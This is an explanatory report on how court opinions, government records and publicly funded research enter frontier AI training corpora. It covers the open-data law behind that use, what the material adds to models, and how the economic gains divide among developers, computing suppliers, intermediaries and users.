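# Who gains when public-sector knowledge is used to train frontier AI models

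## What public-sector knowledge is and how models use it

Public-sector knowledge is the records, data and research that public bodies produce or fund. It includes court judgments, statutes, parliamentary debates, weather observations, census tables and papers by publicly funded scientists. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use this material, usually without paying for it, to train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It becomes part of a model's training corpus, the text and other data from which the model learns.

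Taxpayers have already paid most of the cost of producing public-sector knowledge. The gains from using it in AI can go to the developers, the companies that sell them computing power, intermediaries such as legal publishers, the people who use the models, or the public bodies that produced it. Economists, open-data campaigners and legislators disagree about how large each group's share is and whether governments should try to change the distribution.

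### From a court's website to a chatbot's answer

The US Supreme Court case *Georgia et al. v. Public.Resource.Org, Inc* (2020) was a dispute over who may sell the law. Georgia's official code prints every state statute with annotations beneath it, mostly summaries of court decisions that apply the statute. A division of the publisher LexisNexis drafted the annotations under contract to a state commission. In exchange for the exclusive right to sell the annotated code, the division agreed to cap the price (a printed set cost $412) and provide the unannotated statutes online for free. Public.Resource.Org, a nonprofit that publishes government records, posted the whole code without permission, and the commission sued. The court held, by five votes to four, that the annotations were not eligible for copyright.

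Taxpayers paid the justices and their staff, and they pay for the website where the court posts its opinions free of charge. Free Law Project, a nonprofit in California, then pays to copy opinions from court websites into a free archive called CourtListener. Whiston (2026) reports in *Full CourtListener Data Access via API Now Included with Membership* that the archive holds over nine million decisions from more than 2,000 courts. Keeping it complete also requires scanning printed books, and Price (2026), in *Free Law Project is Scanning America's Case Law*, reported a plan to scan 2.5 million pages of law books by the autumn.

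An opinion can enter a training corpus from the archive. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) put 900,000 CourtListener cases into an open corpus and trained two models on it. Only the developer of a given commercial model could establish whether it learned from the Georgia opinion.

Since May 2026, a chatbot can also retrieve the opinion when someone asks about it. O'Diah (2026) announced a free link between CourtListener and Claude, Anthropic's assistant, in *AI Tools and Assistants such as Claude Can Now Connect*. If a user asks whether a state may copyright its annotated code, Claude can fetch the opinion and answer from it. Free Law Project's *Using the CourtListener MCP in Claude, ChatGPT, and Other AI Assistants* also gives instructions for OpenAI's chatbot.

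Most of the money changes hands after the text has left the court, and the court earns nothing from the sales described here. Developers collect subscriptions and pay part of that money to cloud and chip companies. The CourtListener archive has been available since August in Gemini Enterprise for Legal, a product Google sells to law firms, according to Free Law Project's *The Power of CourtListener Now Integrates With Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise* (2026). LawSites' *Two Legal Research Providers Launch MCP Integrations with Claude* (2026) reports that Thomson Reuters connected its paid legal research service to Claude on the same day as CourtListener. Free Law Project sells memberships at $10 to $100 a month. A lawyer who uses the answer bills a client, while a litigant without a lawyer may pay little or nothing for an explanation that would once have required a consultation fee.

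### Who owns public documents

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1024 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), known as the Open Data Directive, is the main European rule on sharing public-sector documents. Its central term is re-use, which means using a public body's documents for any purpose, commercial or not, other than the original purpose within its public task for which the body made them. A company that trains a model on a ministry's reports is therefore re-using them. As a general rule, member states must allow commercial re-use of the documents within the directive's scope. For documents held by state-controlled companies, and for those in which libraries, museums and archives own the intellectual property, this duty applies only if re-use is allowed at all. The directive leaves out much of what the public pays for, including documents in which third parties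 hold intellectual property, confidential records, and the holdings of public broadcasters. It covers only research data from universities, and that category excludes scientific publications.

Some documents have no copyright owner. US statute denies copyright to the work of federal officials, whatever their job. A separate doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in the Georgia case, covers the states more narrowly. It denies copyright to what judges and legislators write in office, because "no one can own the law". The doctrine doesn't cover officials without power to make or interpret law, so a state agency's engineering report may well be under copyright. It also doesn't cover a private editor's additions. In 1888 the court upheld a law reporter's copyright in headnotes (short summaries printed above a decision) he had written, and commercial legal publishers still add such material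 to copyright-free judgments.

In Britain the state more often keeps the copyright and gives permission in advance through an open licence, which lets anyone re-use material for any purpose, subject at most to conditions such as attribution. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, is available under an open licence, while the licence for court judgments is slightly more restrictive. Companies can build judgments into commercial products without paying a fee or filling in a form, according to The National Archives' *What you can do freely*. Bulk computational analysis, which includes AI training, needs a separate licence, but applying is free, according to The National Archives' *When you need permission*. The agency had granted 34 commercial-type licences and six research licences and refused one application, according to *Find case law licenses*, its reply to a freedom of information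 request. The named holders include LexisNexis, several legal start-ups and three universities, but no frontier developer. Frontier developers may still hold British judgments from other sources, such as web crawls.

The copyright in publicly funded research is often privately owned, because scientists commonly sign it over to the journal that publishes their paper. A corpus builder using only openly licensed text therefore gets only part of the work. Kandpal and colleagues, for instance, took the abstract of every paper on the preprint server arXiv, which releases abstracts without restriction, but took the full text only where the author had chosen an open licence.

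Confidential records are closed to the public, and companies get access by agreement with the body that holds them. Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Government as a Provider of Data for Artificial Intelligence*, describe how Britain's National Health Service gave the AI company DeepMind the health records of 1.6 million patients, under an agreement made in late 2015, for an app to speed up the diagnosis of kidney injuries. The parties had not followed existing safeguards, and oversight bodies imposed sanctions once the project became public. The line between confidential and open records is less clear than the law suggests. O'Diah warns users of the Claude link that court files anyone may read also contain addresses, financial details and medical histories.

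### Training and retrieval

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose output depends on numbers called parameters. Training sets their values. A program splits the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives the model a stretch of text without the next token. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The program then computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it.

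Take the words "no one can own the", with "law" to follow. An untrained model choosing blindly among 50,000 tokens gives "law" a probability of 0.00002, for a penalty of about 10.8. If training on legal text raises the probability to 0.3, the penalty falls to 1.2. Over a whole corpus, training looks for the parameters θ that make the total penalty as small as possible:

L(θ) = −Σ log *p*θ(token *t* | all the tokens before *t*)

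Developers call this stage pretraining, and then train the model further on examples and feedback to make it a useful assistant. The larger of the two training runs by Kandpal and colleagues used two trillion tokens for a model with seven billion parameters, or nearly 300 tokens per parameter. The parameters hold patterns of language, a good deal of factual knowledge and some memorised passages, but they cannot hold that much text word for word. Kandpal and colleagues note that tracing a model's predictions back to the documents that influenced them remains an active area of research. A developer that wanted to pay each court or agency according to its contribution would therefore have no settled way to calculate the payments.

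Retrieval gives a model new information without changing its parameters. When a user asks a question, software searches an outside database and adds the passages it finds to the question, and the model uses both to write its answer. CourtListener connects to Claude this way, through an open standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Retrieval can supply judgments that courts issued after training ended, and it lets the user check the citation. O'Diah calls an answer built on retrieved court data "categorically different" from one that a model gives unaided. Some improvement is likely given how retrieval works, but the claim comes from the organisation that runs the service and is not accompanied by test results. A model can also still misread a judgment that the search has retrieved.

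Training and retrieval put suppliers in very different bargaining positions. For training, a developer needs only one copy of a file and can reuse it for later models, so a supplier that wants payment has to get it before handing the file over. Retrieval needs continuing access as courts issue new judgments and users ask new questions, and the supplier can count the requests. Free Law Project's *Legal APIs and Data* describes both kinds of access: bulk files, which it rates slow to update, and live connections, the fastest of which mirrors the whole database instantly.

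Until May 2026, Free Law Project let every CourtListener user make 5,000 automated requests an hour. Free accounts now get 50 an hour and 125 a day, according to its documentation. The cheapest membership raises the daily limit to 300, and companies that need more can negotiate a commercial agreement. Whiston explained that AI had widened the range of people able to write code, and that the organisation was lowering the default to protect its systems, though most users had never come near the old limit. A developer can avoid some of these limits by building its own search index from a bulk copy, and then needs the supplier only for newer judgments and extras such as citation checking.

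### Routes into a corpus

Public documents reach developers by five main routes, and the same judgment may travel by several of them.

- Web crawling, in which software follows links and copies the pages it finds. Kandpal and colleagues describe the public internet as the standard source of pretraining text, and cite a sharp rise from mid-2023 in the number of websites that block AI crawlers.
- Bulk download from the holder. The US Government Publishing Office offers its documents through an interface for programmers, and Free Law Project's *Bulk Legal Data* describes files containing the full text of court opinions.
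- Ready-made open corpora, whose makers have done the collecting and cleaning. The Common Pile combines 30 sources, among them US regulations, patents, court decisions and Hansard. Kandpal and colleagues describe another, which Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz (2025), in *The KL3M Data Project*, released, as consisting almost exclusively of government documents.
- Digitisation partnerships, for material that exists only on paper. Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *Caselaw Access Project* began with the scanning of over 40 million pages of court decisions between 2013 and 2018, in collaboration with a start-up called Ravel Law. Ravel gave financial support and received eight years of exclusivity in return, according to Digital Scholarship's *Harvard Law School Digitization Project Publishes Nearly 7 Million Court Cases Online*.
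- Paid licences, usually for public material that a private firm has organised. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025) covers a dispute over one: the legal research company Fastcase sued Alexi, a legal AI company, in November 2025, alleging that Alexi had used its licensed and extensively tagged database to train and run a commercial AI product.

Public bodies generally earn nothing when developers get their material through crawling, bulk files or open corpora. Partnerships and licences do involve payment, but in the Harvard and Fastcase examples the deal was between a company and whoever had scanned or tagged the decisions. The courts that wrote the decisions were not involved. Intermediaries also sell their labour. Free Law Project's *Data Consulting* lists OpenAI among its clients and collaborators, but doesn't describe the work.

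### Terms from economics

Data are non-rival, meaning one person can use them without leaving less for others. Two developers and a law student can all read the Georgia judgment at the same time. In *The Value of Data*, Coyle, Diepeveen and colleagues (2020) treat this as the most important economic characteristic of data. They add that data often cost a lot to collect and clean but little to reuse.

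Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more user. Scanning a law book costs the same whether one person or a million people read the result, and sending the file to one more reader costs a fraction of a cent. Charging users only the marginal cost is called marginal-cost pricing, while also charging them for producing the data is called cost recovery. Marginal costs can add up when automated programs request the data, as Free Law Project's new limits suggest.

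Consumer surplus is what users were willing to pay for something minus what they paid. If a tenant would have paid $80 for an explanation of a housing judgment and gets it from a $20 chatbot subscription, the surplus is $60, which doesn't appear in any company's accounts.

To economists, rent is income above what was needed to bring an input or a firm into use. If a publisher would have produced an annotated legal code for $100 a set, but an exclusive right lets it charge $150, the extra $50 is rent. High prices and exclusive deals are weak evidence of rent on their own. Ravel, for example, earned no rent if its eight years of exclusivity did no more than repay its share of the scanning costs with a normal return.

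A complementary asset is something else a firm needs to profit from an input. A legal aid clinic and Google can download the same court opinions, but only Google has the data centres to train a frontier model on them and many customers to sell it to. Who keeps the surplus depends largely on which of these assets is scarce.

### Two starting points

On one view, free re-use is the purpose of public data. The European Commission says that under the directive, public bodies should in general charge no more than marginal cost, so that small firms and start-ups can enter new markets. The EU's open data portal, data.europa.eu, describes the principle as "open by default". The economic argument is that public data is non-rival. When a company copies a judgment, the judgment stays on the court's website and taxpayers lose nothing they had before. A fee would discourage some uses that cost the public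 almost nothing and might have produced a better or cheaper service. The legal argument, which is strongest for statutes and judgments, is that people bound by a text should be able to get it from anyone willing to supply it.

Writers more sceptical of open access focus on what happens after the data is copied. In Open Future's *Openness, Power, and the Paradox of Open Data in the Digital Omnibus* (2025), Paul Keller argues that formally open access can disproportionately benefit those with the scale, infrastructure and capital to exploit it. The same permission is worth far more to a company with data centres than to a town library. Common Wealth's *Digital Public Assets* goes further, questioning whether unrestricted free access serves the public good and proposing that publicly held data be treated as a collective asset. Coyle and colleagues share some of this concern, warning that value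 may concentrate in a few hands and that taxpayers may not get a fair return. But they also think that markets left alone share too little data, so they partly agree with supporters of open access.

Defenders of free re-use and their critics can both accept that copying public data leaves the original intact. Defenders find the public no worse off than if the company had never used the data, while critics compare the present with a world in which the company used the data and the public received more of the proceeds. The choice between these comparisons depends partly on facts, mainly how much of the gain reaches users through competition among developers and how many re-users a fee would drive away.

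The disagreement has now reached EU lawmakers. In its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, the Commission proposed letting public bodies charge very large companies more and set special licence terms for them. COMMUNIA (2026), an association that campaigns for the public domain, objects that this weakens the principle of openness by default. Keller supports the higher charges but opposes the special licences, which could break up a system that works because everyone uses the same few standard terms. A draft opinion in the European Parliament (2026) similarly accepts that the imbalances are a legitimate concern but seeks to preserve open and standard licences. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but the rule remains a proposal.

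## How much public material is in training corpora and what it adds

The best evidence on how much training text comes from public bodies is in open corpora, whose makers publish the size of each source. In each of three well-documented corpora, court opinions, government documents, patents and research papers together make up more than a third of the filtered text. Research papers are usually the largest group. Frontier developers publish far less about their training data. Establishing what the material adds to a model is even harder, and estimates of its value range from nothing to billions of dollars, depending on the method.

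### Shares in the open corpora

*The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes an early large training corpus and lists all 22 of its sources, which include web pages, books, computer code and several kinds of public record. Biomedical papers from PubMed Central, a free archive run by a US government agency, made up 14.4% of the text, more than any other source except web pages. The archive is so large partly because the US National Institutes of Health has required papers from research it funds to be deposited there since 2008.

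*Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) contains about two trillion tokens in many languages. Government, legal and financial documents account for 407 billion of them, and about half of those are official actions of the US patent office from 2019 to 2022. The corpus has more tokens of legislation from EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database (65 billion), than of US court opinions (36 billion), partly because it includes EU laws in 24 languages. Kandpal and colleagues' Common Pile is almost entirely in English.

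| Share of text (%) | The Pile | Common Corpus | Common Pile, after filtering | Common Pile, as used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court opinions | 6.1 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| Patents and patent-office documents | 3.7 | 10.0 | 36.0 | 4.1 |
| Other government and legal text | 0.7 | 8.5 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Research papers and abstracts | 27.1 | 14.1 | 19.1 | 34.4 |

The two columns for the Common Pile differ because Kandpal and colleagues gave some sources more weight than others. They first trained a small model on each large source alone and tested it on common sense and general knowledge. They then included the largest collection of research papers six times in the final mixture, but only a quarter of the patent text. They also included Hansard and US regulations six times, because they assumed that their smaller sources were good. For the last stage of training, on about 38 billion tokens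 of high-quality text, they kept some research papers and dropped court opinions, patents and all other government documents. Their tests did not cover legal research or advice on benefits, so the low weight for court opinions does not show how valuable they would be in a product for lawyers.

These shares overstate what a commercial developer takes from the public sector. They include patents, which applicants and their lawyers write, and research, only some of which is publicly funded. Open corpora also leave out most of the web because it is under copyright, which raises the share of everything else. Langlais and colleagues note that recent models with published figures trained on 14 to 36 trillion tokens. If a developer added Langlais and colleagues' whole government collection once to a corpus of that size, it would make up 1.1% to 2.9% of the text, and US court opinions would make up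 0.1% to 0.3%.

Web crawls also add public documents, but perhaps fewer than expected. Langlais and colleagues compared their Common Corpus with the top 1,000 sites in FineWeb, a large collection of filtered web text, and found that less than 2% of pages overlapped. Crawlers mostly collect ordinary web pages, while much of Common Corpus comes from PDF files.

### What frontier developers disclose

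The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes as a "common minimal baseline". Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated four days earlier. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) followed on 2 September, and its description of the data also covers all later releases in that model's lifecycle.

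The summaries have not settled much so far. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) proposed a way to grade them. The project's website, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, reports scores for 80 summaries on transparency and usefulness, and describes many problems with vague or incomplete information and with finding the documents. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these rules, is investigating whether developers have complied and can seek fines if they have not.

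Even a complete list of sources would not show how much each one contributed to a model's training. Patents are 36% of the filtered Common Pile but 4% of the text used to train the model, and only someone who knows the mixing weights can work out the second figure. Outsiders generally cannot establish what share of a frontier corpus consists of court opinions, how many times the model was trained on them, or whether the copies came from a court, an archive or a crawl.

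### Removing public text from a model

The most direct way to value a source is to train a model with and without it and compare the results. For a frontier model this would be extremely expensive, and outsiders do not have the corpus. Majithia and Simperl (2024), in *Methods to Assess the UK Government's Current Role as a Data Provider*, used a shortcut called unlearning, which reverses training by adjusting the model to increase its prediction error on chosen text. Additional terms in the calculation keep its predictions on other text roughly unchanged.

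The two researchers, who worked at the Open Data Institute in London, chose about 20 pages from British government websites. Most dealt with Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, and Child Benefit. They made five small models forget the pages: two versions each of Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Google's Gemma (2 billion), and one of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (3 billion). Before and after the procedure, each model answered 18 questions a citizen might ask, plus a control question about welfare in the United States. Majithia marked all 190 answers by hand.

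After unlearning, knowledge errors, including omissions, rose by an average of 42.6%, while fluency and formatting barely changed. This is a relative increase, so a model that had made ten errors would now make about 14. One Llama model that had correctly explained how Child Benefit interacts with other benefits now described an effect on Child Benefit that does not exist.

Some answers, such as those about mental health support for veterans, were no worse after unlearning, but those about advance payments of Universal Credit and drawing Child Benefit abroad were much worse. To find out why, Majithia and Simperl took the first ten non-government results of a Google search for each question and counted how many could answer it. The fewer there were, the more harm unlearning did. A government page apparently adds most where few other sources have the same information.

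Unlearning a page may remove more knowledge than leaving it out of training would. Lowering the probability of a sentence about Child Benefit may also damage what the model learned from charities and newspapers, making the page's contribution look larger than it is. The only control question was about another country, so it was unlikely to reveal this damage. The experiment used 20 pages, 18 questions and a single marker, so it is better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is. Larger models may have learned the same facts from more sources, and a chatbot with retrieval can look the page up. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on a closed model such as Claude, because unlearning changes the model's parameters, which the company keeps private.

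Majithia and Simperl also tested whether models could reproduce official statistics from data.gov.uk, the British government's data portal. They picked five datasets, on subjects such as smoke alarms, rail injuries and police stop and search, and prompted three model families for specific figures. Some prompts were sentences to complete, while others imitated a spreadsheet and included up to five earlier years of data as a hint. The Open Data Institute reports that the models gave the right figure in five of 195 attempts. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages widely used for training, had captured 13,556 pages of the portal by April 2024, but the figures are often in downloadable files that crawlers miss.

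The researchers' conclusion that the portal "is not a data provider for AI" is stronger than their results support. Gemma and Qwen also failed to produce the Bank of England's interest rate and the size of the British population, which newspapers print often, so their failure on rail injuries is weak evidence about what was in their training corpora. Only Llama's results are stronger evidence, because it got some of these control figures right.

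Retraining from scratch is feasible for small models. Kandpal and colleagues trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each of several corpora. On every test, the model trained on their own mixture beat the one trained on KL3M, which consists almost entirely of government documents. It also beat a model trained on FineWeb's web pages on tests of school and academic knowledge, but did worse on most tests of common sense. The researchers suggest that the large share of scholarly text in their mixture may explain its good results. The corpora differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one source, but it suggests that government text alone is poor training data for a general-purpose model.

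### Dividing the credit between overlapping sources

The removal method leaves part of a model's value unassigned when two sources hold much of the same information. Suppose a model is worth 10, in whatever unit, when trained only on an archive of court opinions, 10 when trained only on a collection of law-firm articles, and 12 when trained on both. Removing either source lowers the value from 12 to 10, so the method credits each with 2. Those credits total 4, leaving 8 unassigned.

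The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides the whole 12. It gives each source its average contribution over all the orders in which the sources could arrive. Let N be the set of all *n* sources, and v(S) the value of a model trained only on the sources in a subset S. The credit for source *i* is then

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |S|! (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ v(S ∪ {*i*}) − v(S) ]

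where the sum runs over every subset S that does not contain *i*. The second bracket is what *i* adds to the sources already present. The first is the fraction of all orders in which exactly those sources come before it.

Two sources have two possible orders, each weighted one half. The archive adds 10 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its credit is ½ × 10 + ½ × 2 = 6. The articles also get 6, for a total of 12. Six is reasonable if the aim is to share a joint product fairly. But a developer that already has the articles would pay at most 2 for the archive, because that is all it would gain.

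Duplicates distort the formula's results, and public documents exist in many copies. If another website posts an identical copy of the archive, each copy receives 3.67 and the articles receive 4.67. Together, the two copies receive 7.33 instead of 6, although the second copy adds no new information. A payment scheme built on the formula would therefore have to detect duplicates and decide whether to pay the court or the website.

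Calculating exact Shapley values for a language model is not feasible. The formula needs v(S) for every subset, and the Common Pile's 30 sources have more than a billion subsets, each requiring a separate training run. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025), two members of the Common Pile team, review approximations, including some from the same branch of game theory, and conclude that many remain impractical for large language models. Comparing the wording of a model's answers with its training documents takes much less computation, but they doubt that this is accurate enough to decide who gets paid.

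### The cost of writing it again

Kandpal and Raffel avoid the problem of credit by estimating what it would cost to pay people to write a corpus from scratch. They assume that a worker types 30 words a minute and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries:

cost = number of words ÷ 1,800 words an hour × $3.85

This comes to about a fifth of a cent per word. The estimate is deliberately low and allows almost no time for thought, research or editing. At that rate, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560, but its publisher spent $32 million on the fifteenth edition before printing.

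They applied the formula to 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. The corpus always cost more than the training run, usually 10 to 1,000 times as much, and 300 times as much for GPT-4. They also found that a recent corpus cost more than a tenth of annual revenue at eight of ten organisations, and more than the full year's revenue at three.

The formula gives about $550 million for the government collection in Common Corpus, which has 258 billion words. It gives roughly $50 million for the US court opinions in the corpus, which is implausibly low for case law that goes back to 1658. With realistic wages for judges and civil servants, the cost would be many times higher.

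However, a developer may gain less from a text than it would cost to replace. Courts write opinions to decide cases and would have written them without AI. A developer that lost access to these opinions would use commentary, textbooks and news reports and accept a somewhat worse model rather than hire people to write new ones. Replacement cost also rises with every extra word, even if the words repeat what other sources contain.

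Kandpal and Raffel favour compensating people whose text is used to train models, but they also give the arguments against it. One is that a model owes nothing to the writers of the public text it learns from, just as a software engineer who earns a promotion after reading a useful blog post owes nothing to the blogger. Another is that compulsory payment could leave only the richest companies able to train large models. They accept that writers who release text under a permissive licence arguably have a weaker claim to payment. The same reasoning would apply to governments that publish under open licences, although the licence was chosen by officials rather than by the taxpayers who paid for the text.

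### What buyers pay for data

Developers pay for some data, and those prices offer another measure of its value. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) catalogues deals from 2020 to 2025 and sorts them by how the parties set the price.

| Type of pricing | What the buyer pays for | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Per unit | Each book, image or minute of video | HarperCollins books at $5,000 a title, half of it for the author; stock images at 2 to 4 cents each |
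| Aggregate licence | Access to a whole collection or feed for a fixed period | News Corp and OpenAI, over $250 million for five years; Reddit and Google, about $60 million a year |
| Service | Labelling, cleaning or checking of existing data | Scale AI's annotation platform |
| Commissioning | New material made to order | Mercor, which hires experts to write training data and had annual revenue of about $450 million |
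| Open commons | Nothing | The Protein Data Bank of biological structures; Common Crawl |

They add another category, data that people hand over in exchange for a free or cheap service. Reddit's users posted on those terms, and the company then sold access to their posts. The original creators received a share in only 7 of 24 major deals. Academic publishers have made similar deals for research articles.

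The prices vary far more than the length of the texts can explain. If a book has 70,000 words, $5,000 is about 7 cents a word, more than 30 times the cost Kandpal and Raffel assume for writing it. At 7 cents a word, the government documents in Common Corpus would cost $18 billion, but developers can download the whole collection for free.

The seller's power to refuse accounts for much of the difference. HarperCollins can withhold a book still in copyright, and Reddit can cut off its feed of new posts, but neither a court nor an archive can withdraw an opinion that already exists in several free copies. Some prices also cover more than data. News Corp's deal was exclusive, which raises the price, and paid partly in credits for OpenAI's services. A developer may also buy a licence to avoid a lawsuit. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas's record of deals is incomplete because they worked from announcements,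 company filings and press reports, and most data deals stay private.

Free public data also limits what private sellers can charge. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe open datasets as a competitive baseline, since a buyer will not pay much for data it can nearly match for free. Developers therefore receive part of the benefit of public data as lower prices from other suppliers, and price records will not show that saving.

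### Why the total can be large and each price small

A buyer pays for what a new source adds to what it already has. In the example of the archive and the articles, the first source of legal text is worth at least 10, but the second adds only 2. A frontier developer already has trillions of tokens, so it is almost always buying something like the second source.

Research on scaling supports the same conclusion. According to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, performance typically improves with the size of the dataset as a power law, with an exponent between 0.3 and 0.5. If the part of a model's error that more data could remove is proportional to D^(−0.3), where D is the amount of data, then doubling the data cuts this error by 19%. Removing 2% of the data, about the share of court opinions in the two newer corpora, raises it by only 0.6%. With an exponent of 0.5, the figures are 29% and 1%. But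 the formula ignores differences between tokens. A model trained without court opinions might lose little on average and still be much worse at law, just as the models in the unlearning experiment did badly on particular questions about benefits.

Bargaining widens the gap between total value and price. If the owners of the archive and the articles negotiate separately, neither can get more than 2, because the developer can always use the other's material instead. Together, they can threaten to withhold the entire 12. Collective licensing depends on this difference, so it would do little for material that is already free to copy, unless the law changed or the holders had something new to offer.

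Data is also awkward to sell one source at a time. A buyer cannot judge its quality without examining it, and may then have a copy. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this the verification paradox and argue that it makes brokers and other intermediaries essential. Small public bodies would face this problem and the cost of negotiating each contract.

### Synthetic data and reinforcement learning

Synthetic data and reinforcement learning could make public text less valuable by giving developers a substitute. Synthetic data is material that a model generates for training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes successful behaviour more likely.

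The evidence from 2026 is thin and supports only partial substitution of synthetic text for real-world data. In the August revision of their paper, Oderinwale and Kazlauskas write that firms can replace some data by using computing power to generate synthetic text, but that this text cannot fully replace varied real-world data for unusual cases and new fields. They add that nobody has yet measured how much synthetic text makes up for a given loss of real-world data. They also find that curated material for the later stages of training sells at premium prices, and Mercor's revenue shows strong demand for new expert work. Those prices and revenue show where developers spend additional money, but they are weak evidence that public text has become less useful, because it was already free.

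Synthetic data can create new uses for public documents. A model that writes training text has learned from human writing, and it often needs a source document to work from. Langlais and colleagues report that Common Corpus has already been used to make synthetic datasets. They also describe scientific papers as a primary focus of training data because these papers affect how well models reason.

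Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. This kind of practice may reduce the need for more worked examples from public research papers. But a model cannot learn from it what a court decided last week or what the rate of Child Benefit will be next year. Those facts have to be supplied in training or through retrieval, which makes new judgments, benefit rules and statistics harder to replace. The easiest public texts to replace are probably old ones that mainly teach a model how formal prose works, since many other documents can do the same.

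## How the gains are split among developers, suppliers and users

Economic theory predicts that when every competitor can get an input for free, none of them will profit from it for long. The gain goes to users if new firms can enter the market, and otherwise to whoever owns something scarce that firms need alongside the free input. In 2026 computing power is scarce, and the chip maker NVIDIA earns far higher margins than OpenAI or Anthropic. Surveys suggest that users also gain a lot. Nobody has established how much of either gain comes from public data.

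### Why free data gives no developer an advantage

Suppose one developer had the only copy of a country's court opinions. Its model would be better at law than its rivals', so the developer could charge lawyers more. Once rivals downloaded the same opinions, they could offer the same improvement, and competition would drive the price down until the extra profit was gone. Developers would still need the opinions, because a model that was bad at law would lose customers.

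Oderinwale and Kazlauskas summarise a 2020 analysis by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti as showing that non-rivalry in data produces increasing returns to scale and puts private incentives in conflict with social efficiency. A firm that doubles its staff and computers does not have to buy twice as much data, because the larger business can use the same data throughout. The conflict arises because an owner may profit from keeping data away from rivals, even though sharing it would cost almost nothing. A court that publishes its opinions removes this conflict for those opinions, but the increasing returns remain and give an advantage to developers that are already large.

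In *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), the economist David Teece explained that when an innovation is easy to copy, the profits tend to go to the owners of complementary assets, such as factories, sales networks and service staff. One of his examples was the British company EMI, which launched the first CT scanner in the early 1970s and lost its lead within the decade to American rivals. Hospitals needed training and maintenance, which companies such as General Electric were better placed to provide. A public dataset is an extreme case of an easily copied innovation, because anyone can download it.

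In *Data value and data governance*, Savona (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from Marxian economics, arguing that high profits from data become rents once exclusive control over data and digital infrastructure keeps competitors out. Savona writes mainly about personal data, which companies can keep to themselves. Only the part of the argument about infrastructure applies to published judgments, because no developer controls access to them.

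A developer can still gain an edge by preparing free data better than its rivals, for example by correcting scanning errors or finding the best weight for each source in the training mixture. It can keep the improved data and its methods secret. Its extra profit comes from that work and lasts only until competitors do the work equally well.

### A worked example

A simple market model shows how the same free data can benefit different groups. Let P be the price of a chatbot subscription and Q the number sold, with demand P = 100 − Q. Serving each subscriber costs a firm 40, and each firm also has a fixed cost F for training its model and obtaining data. The firms are identical and each chooses how much to sell, taking the others' sales as given (Cournot competition).

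A firm that sells *q* subscriptions makes a profit of

*q*(100 − Q − 40) − F

The profit is highest when 60 − Q − *q* = 0. With *n* identical firms Q equals *nq*, so

*q* = 60/(*n* + 1)

price = 40 + 60/(*n* + 1)

profit per firm = [60/(*n* + 1)]² − F

Consumer surplus is the area between the demand line and the price, which is Q²/2.

When each firm has a fixed cost of 225, the market supports three firms. Each sells 15 subscriptions at a price of 55, which is 15 more than each subscription costs to serve, so it earns 225 above its serving costs and just covers its fixed cost. A fourth firm would stay out, because with four firms each would earn only 144 above its serving costs.

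With free public data, firms no longer have to buy or write equivalent text, so each firm's fixed cost falls to 100. The three firms then make a profit of 125 each, which attracts newcomers until there are five firms. Each sells 10 subscriptions at a price of 50 and earns 100, which just covers its fixed cost. Developers again make no profit, while users are better off by 237.5. Most of that gain, 225, comes from users paying 5 less for each of the original 45 subscriptions.

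However, entry may be impossible. If there is only enough computing power for three firms, the price stays at 55, the three keep their combined profit of 375, and users gain nothing.

The supplier of computing power may be able to take that profit. If a single chip or cloud supplier serves all three developers and can raise its fixed charge to each by 125, they would rather pay than close, and the supplier ends up with the whole 375. In their accounts, the developers would appear to have gained nothing from the free data.

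| | Firms | Price | Consumer surplus | Developers' profit | Supplier's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data is free | 3 | 55 | 1,012.5 | 0 | 0 | 1,012.5 |
| Free data, open entry | 5 | 50 | 1,250 | 0 | 0 | 1,250 |
| Free data, computing power for three firms | 3 | 55 | 1,012.5 | 375 | 0 | 1,387.5 |
| Free data, one supplier with market power | 3 | 55 | 1,012.5 | 0 | 375 | 1,387.5 |

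A supplier that could charge any price would earn even more by serving only one developer. That developer would set a price of 70 and earn 800 after its fixed cost, all of which the supplier could take. Competition law, rival suppliers and long contracts make this harder, so the figure of 375 applies to a supplier with considerable but limited power.

In the example, public data only reduces fixed costs. Data can also improve the product, as the British government's benefits pages apparently did in the unlearning experiment. If better answers make a subscription worth 4 more to every user, while the number of firms stays at three and the fixed cost does not change, the price rises only from 55 to 56. Consumer surplus grows by 139.5 and profits by 93. Users can therefore gain from public data even when new firms cannot enter, if the data improves the product.

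### What the example implies for policy

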